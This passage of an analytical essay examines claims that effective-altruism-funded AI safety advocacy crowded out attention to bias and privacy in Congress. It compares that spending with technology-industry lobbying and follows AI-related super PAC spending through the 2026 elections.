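The charge of crowding out predates Politico's series. In December 2022, Gebru wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and speeding up a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. A year later the argument had moved to Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that people working on technology policy felt they would "get one shot" before Congress lost interest. If so, time spent on extinction risk would leave less for bias and privacy. Raji feared that the resulting policies would be "fundamentally inappropriate".

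Some lawmakers were also impatient with the focus on existential risk. Senator Cory Booker told Politico that he was concerned about existential risks but stressed "the immediacy of what we've already been using", such as software that sorts job applications. Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, complained at an October 2023 hearing that the debate tended to become "fixated on dramatic existential risks". Representative Ted Lieu thought those who warned of catastrophe were sincere, but said very few of the people approaching him asked him to regulate facial recognition because of bias.

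Lieu was describing the advocacy he received, which is better evidence than a general impression of the debate in Washington. His account suggests that one camp had more people available to visit congressional offices. Civil-society groups also had access. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Booker attended. But Raji described them as a loose alliance facing a movement that was "much more coordinated", and Hanson called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

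Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it was a mistake to treat its focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". He recalled that people had mocked its work on pandemics as speculative before COVID-19, and argued that data on catastrophes is bound to be limited because they have not happened yet. He also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about these risks. His argument is a fair defence of studying them, but it does not address Venkatasubramanian's question of how a legislature should divide its limited time.

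Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said Congress could and should deal with near-term and existential risks together, and that people who accused the movement of trying to distract lawmakers were "full of it". But in the same interview he dismissed the critics' concern about racial bias in facial recognition as a "major distraction" that rested on "cherry-picked examples".

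Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who counts himself a member of the AI safety community, argued that the rival camps had a shared interest. In Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, he pointed out that both had supported Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act, and that both wanted mandatory evaluations of AI systems. He wrote that their common opponent was a technology industry trying to avoid regulation altogether. Agreement on those two measures counts against the idea that attention to one kind of risk must come at the expense of the other. It is weaker evidence about Congress, since the president issued the order without a vote there and the AI Act is European law.

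The critics offered little evidence of displacement beyond testimony. Neither they nor Politico identified a bill on bias or privacy that stalled because its sponsors had turned to catastrophic risk. They also didn't compare the number of hearings on each subject before and after the fellows arrived. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before Horizon placed any fellows, so the lack of one in 2023 doesn't show that the fellows drew attention away from privacy.

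The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is some evidence that the funding did not crowd out present-day harms. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow from OpenAI in his office, yet the framework covered facial recognition, deepfakes, privacy violations and the protection of children as well as models like GPT-4. Rounds, another senator with a fellow, told reporters that AI-assisted biological warfare kept him up at night, but he did not want to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. The network may have influenced which dangers he talked about without persuading him to regulate them.

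AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) based a later version of the charge on spending, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sum shows how much one funder cared about the subject, but it would show crowding out only if the money would otherwise have gone to research on present-day harms. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, so malaria nets seem at least as likely an alternative.

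### The Johns Hopkins dispute

One critic, the Rutgers University biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell, did describe other work being crowded out at an institution. She had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which received extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. Connell told Politico that her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics. She said they did this explicitly to secure more Open Philanthropy grants.

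The centre denied this in a statement that *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted. Its spokesperson said that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to work on existential-level risks. The second point partly misses Connell's complaint, because she had spoken of catastrophic risks, which include pandemics that could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival. The first point is stronger, because an organisation that already specialised in severe outbreaks had its own reasons to keep studying them.

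Politico cited no document or second witness to support Connell's account of the pressure, and she did not name a project that the centre had dropped. Her account also concerned biosecurity, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But she described a plausible way that a dominant funder could narrow a field without giving orders, because managers can guess what it will fund next. Other researchers in the story asked for anonymity because they feared losing money or suffering retaliation from groups linked to the movement. Their fear fits Connell's description, but their anonymity prevents readers from checking what they said.

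### The charges change hands

By the end of 2023, people who wanted less regulation were using similar arguments. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said supporters of open-source AI believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen led a group of self-styled accelerationists against plans to slow AI down. Raji had also warned about entrenched companies, but she wanted Congress to write different rules, while Andreessen counted "tech ethics" among his enemies, according to Transformer. Nick Clegg of Meta urged policymakers to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". Hashim suspected that Meta wanted to keep supporters of regulation divided, though he offered no direct evidence.

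In September 2026 the Trump administration took up the attack. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026), an executive at the software company Palantir, wrote that EA money ran through the institutions seeking to build and govern AI, and that the movement was trying to restrict the public's access to AI.

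This version left out bias and privacy. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. She also cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Concern this widespread is harder to attribute to one couple's grants.

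Two months later, people who wanted tougher restraints on AI revived the charge of self-interest. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which argued that "humanists" should take over the lead from a movement that had grown too close to the companies. Some of the ties had become stronger since 2023. Karnofsky had gone to work for Anthropic, and so had Joe Carlsmith, a senior Open Philanthropy researcher, who explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

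But some former allies had also turned against the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing", which would be an odd request if he were trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

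Future donations may be a bigger problem for the movement's independence than Moskovitz's original investment. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of that money goes to AI policy groups, their budgets will depend on the success of a company they may want the government to restrain.

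## How the spending compared with industry lobbying

Defenders of Open Philanthropy's grantees responded to the Politico stories by pointing out that technology companies spent far more on lobbying. That is true under the federal definition of lobbying. But most of the money Bordelon traced had paid for fellowships and research, which that definition excludes, so any comparison depends on which spending is counted.

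### What a lobbying disclosure leaves out

Organisations that lobby the federal government file quarterly disclosures that name their lobbyists, list the issues they raised and the parts of government they approached, and report their total spending. They do not have to divide that total by issue. Meta reported $7.1 million for the first quarter of 2026, which covered lobbying on privacy, encryption, copyright and children's safety as well as AI (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their lobbying money goes on AI.

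Some spending on influence does not appear in lobbying filings. The defence company TurbineOne pays a Washington firm, Forbes Tate Partners, for help with its message on AI. Because the firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, neither has to disclose the fees, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* explained.

Most of Open Philanthropy's grants did not appear in the lobbying filings either. A foundation does not report a fellow's salary or a research centre's budget as lobbying. The law also exempts testimony to a congressional committee, so Alstott's six recommendations to the Senate did not count as lobbying. The filings also leave out corporate gifts, including the money that Microsoft, Google and others gave for the AAAS fellows.

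### Two nonprofits and the largest companies

On 23 February 2024 Politico reported that two groups worried about AI catastrophe, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. The table compares these sums with Open Philanthropy's AI grants and the companies' lobbying spending. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Tech Edition (2025), and those for the other companies from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

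| Who spent it | How much | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023 | Lobbying |
| Center for AI Safety | Close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023 | Lobbying |
| Open Philanthropy | More than $330 million up to October 2023 | AI grants, much of the money for technical research |
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
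| Anthropic | $280,000 in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 in 2023, $1.7 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
| Meta | $19.3 million in 2023, $24.2 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
| Amazon | $17.8 million in 2023, $17.6 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
| Google | $12 million in 2023, $12.1 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
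| Microsoft | $9 million in 2023, $9.5 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |
| Apple | $9.6 million in 2023, $7.7 million in 2024 | Lobbying on all issues |

The two nonprofits together spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying in three months, almost as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2023. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple together spent about $68 million that year, or roughly $17 million a quarter, about 85 times the nonprofits' total. Even if only a twentieth of that went to lobbying on AI, the five companies would have outspent the two nonprofits by about four to one.

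The February story reported critics' view that the nonprofits' lobbying was "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". In *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, the blogger technoskeptic objected that Politico had chosen the wrong target, because groups sceptical of the race to build artificial general intelligence "are being outspent by at least 200-to-one". Nobody can verify that ratio while the AI share of corporate lobbying is unknown, but the complaint that industry spent far more was fair for registered lobbying.

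The comparison changes when grants are included. Open Philanthropy's $330 million was almost five times what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2023, though that total covers several years. Grants to policy organisations are more comparable to lobbying. Those to CSET, RAND and Horizon alone came to more than $130 million between 2019 and 2023, although not all of that paid for work on AI. Critics were therefore right that the nonprofits' filings covered only a small part of the network's spending on policy. But nobody has added up the companies' own gifts to think tanks and universities, so a full comparison isn't possible.

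Axios reported that technology lobbying rose from $68 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024, based on filings. The first figure matches the total for the five largest companies, while the second seems to include OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance as well. The two figures imply a 26% rise, but spending by the same nine companies rose about 9%.

### Counting organisations and lobbyists

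Lobbying filings do not show how much money went on AI, so researchers have counted the organisations that mention it. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, searched the filings for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. It found 158 organisations in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The count rose by about 41% from 2023 to 2024. Some reports gave the rise as 141%, which is the 2024 count as a percentage of the 2023 count. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives a lower 2024 figure of 462, which covers only part of the year.

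These counts are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but poor evidence of how much each organisation lobbied on it, because a hospital that raised AI once counts as much as Microsoft. OpenSecrets also found that the organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent a total of $957 million, but that figure covers their lobbying on every issue.

The consumer group Public Citizen counted lobbyists instead. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) searched House filings for a wider set of terms, including "autonomous" and "facial recognition". They found 566 clients that hired 3,410 lobbyists in 2023, up from 1,552 lobbyists the year before. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists, but the technology industry hired only about 20%. The Chamber of Commerce hired the most, with 81, followed by the tax-software company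 Intuit, with 64.

The figure of 3,410 overstates the number of people by 60%. Cheng and Tanglis counted lobbyists once per client, so someone who worked for both Apple and Oracle was counted twice, and they separately reported 2,136 individuals. Counting individuals instead would probably change the 85% corporate share little, because clients would have to share lobbyists very unevenly to turn it into a minority. A bigger weakness is that the filings do not show whether a lobbyist spent an hour or a whole year on AI.

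Of the 50 clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2023, Cheng and Tanglis identified five that did not represent corporate interests: two hospitals, the AFL-CIO union federation, the pensioners' group AARP and the National Fair Housing Alliance. None of the five was devoted to catastrophic risk. The Fair Housing Alliance fights discrimination, one of the present-day harms that critics thought Congress was neglecting. People worried about extinction were therefore not crowding out other groups by the number of their registered lobbyists, though they may have had an advantage in fellowships.

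RAND staff helped write the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, but many other outsiders were also trying to influence the administration. According to the same data, 323 lobbyists approached the White House for clients with an interest in AI in the first quarter of 2023, and 931 did in the last quarter, when Biden signed the order. RAND staff may have had better access than most of them because of their work on the rules.

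### The industry's campaign in 2024

Bordelon's May 2024 story described a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and groups backed by the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. According to passages quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, they were spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict safety rules and "get lawmakers to worry about China instead". They told Congress that tight rules would let China take the lead and deprive Americans of the opportunities AI offered.

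The companies had particular interests as well as a general dislike of regulation. Nvidia, which had hired its first lobbyist only in late 2022, attacked a CNAS proposal to build controls into the advanced chips it sells so that governments could monitor or limit their use. CNAS had taken money from Open Philanthropy, so Nvidia's lobbyists were directly opposing a grantee's proposal.

Politico found that several influential members of Congress sounded less eager to regulate AI than before. Ted Lieu had called for regulation in 2023 and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A year later he was leading the House AI task force with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and wanted a more specific case before legislating. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said. Obernolte and Senator Young also sounded less ready for strict rules.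 Young was one of the senators with a Horizon fellow, and his shift suggests that having a fellow did little to determine a senator's position.

It is harder to say that lobbying caused the change. Christopher Padilla of IBM told Politico that his company's lobbyists had outmanoeuvred the AI safety side, which had fewer connections in Washington and knew less about how it worked. But lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate their success. The reason Lieu gave was also a sensible one for a legislator, and it suggested a gap in the safety groups' case as much as skill on the industry's part.

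The Center for AI Safety responded by repeating Politico's account in its newsletter and disclosing that its own Action Fund also lobbied. It cited Time's report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported regulation in public, tended to ask for "very permissive or voluntary regulations" in private. If that is right, it weakens the theory behind the February story, because companies hoping to use safety rules against their competitors would have wanted binding ones. The Center for AI Policy had published a model bill in April 2024 that would have required permits for the most dangerous systems, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to prevent regulation. Hashim had already argued that the industry was the real opponent of both AI camps, and the May story gave him better evidence for it.

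Much of the industry's lobbying consisted of teaching members of Congress about AI. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the Associated Press that his side was "pushing on an open door" because members wanted to learn. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, also said that offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote was "incredibly powerful". Fellows and think tanks do something similar, which weakens the distinction between neutral expertise and lobbying that both the companies and Open Philanthropy's grantees relied on. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, thought academics could not compete with the companies, and compared the attempt to explaining something "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".

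### What happened to licensing

Licensing, the proposal that had worried critics most in 2023, made no progress in Congress. In May 2024 the Senate working group led by Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published its roadmap for AI legislation, which covered funding for AI development and assessments of AI risks but did not call for licensing. Later that year lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the industry's campaign was succeeding, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI.

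Congress might have passed nothing anyway, so its inaction doesn't show how well the companies lobbied. But it is evidence against the claim, in the headline of Bordelon's first story, that a network of AI advisers "took over Washington". Open Philanthropy's grantees had fellows in relevant offices and sympathetic witnesses at hearings, but their most ambitious proposal still failed. The executive branch was a more promising route until Trump rescinded Biden's order.

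### Lobbying and elections since 2025

The companies' spending has kept growing. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government estimated that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million that year from clients with AI on their filings. That estimate leaves out the companies' in-house lobbyists but includes fees for other issues listed on the same filings, so it could be too low or too high.

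Lobbying spending by Anthropic and OpenAI grew fastest, from a low base. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent $2.2 million in the same six months. In the third quarter, the two companies and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) from POGO, the watchdog group where Stretton works. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) found that Meta still led the large technology companies that quarter, with $5.9 million.

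The rise in Anthropic's lobbying spending reflects more than a push for safety rules. Its lobbyists discussed AI safety standards, but they also dealt with a Pentagon dispute over military use of its models and with export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on the company in June 2026.

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, only 31 of whom represented more than one of the six companies. Issue One put Alphabet's lobbying spending for the quarter at $5.3 million, while Axios put Google's at $3.57 million, probably because they included different numbers of the parent company's registered entities.

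By then the larger sums were going into elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with them, and none of that spending is reported as lobbying. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light AI regulation and a single set of national rules, began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another main donor. Sludge (2026) reported that the network claimed to have $125 million by early 2026.

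A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Public First's budget shows that he was exaggerating. But much of the money for regulation now comes from an AI company and its chief executive, which makes the old suspicion of self-interest more reasonable than it was when Moskovitz's foundation was the main source.

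The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had helped write the state's AI safety law and was running for the House. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

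AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats over the cycle. In the closest general-election races, most Republicans backed by either side lost, so the results probably reflect a poor year for Republicans more than a verdict on AI regulation. Leading the Future's most expensive defeat in a competitive November race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."
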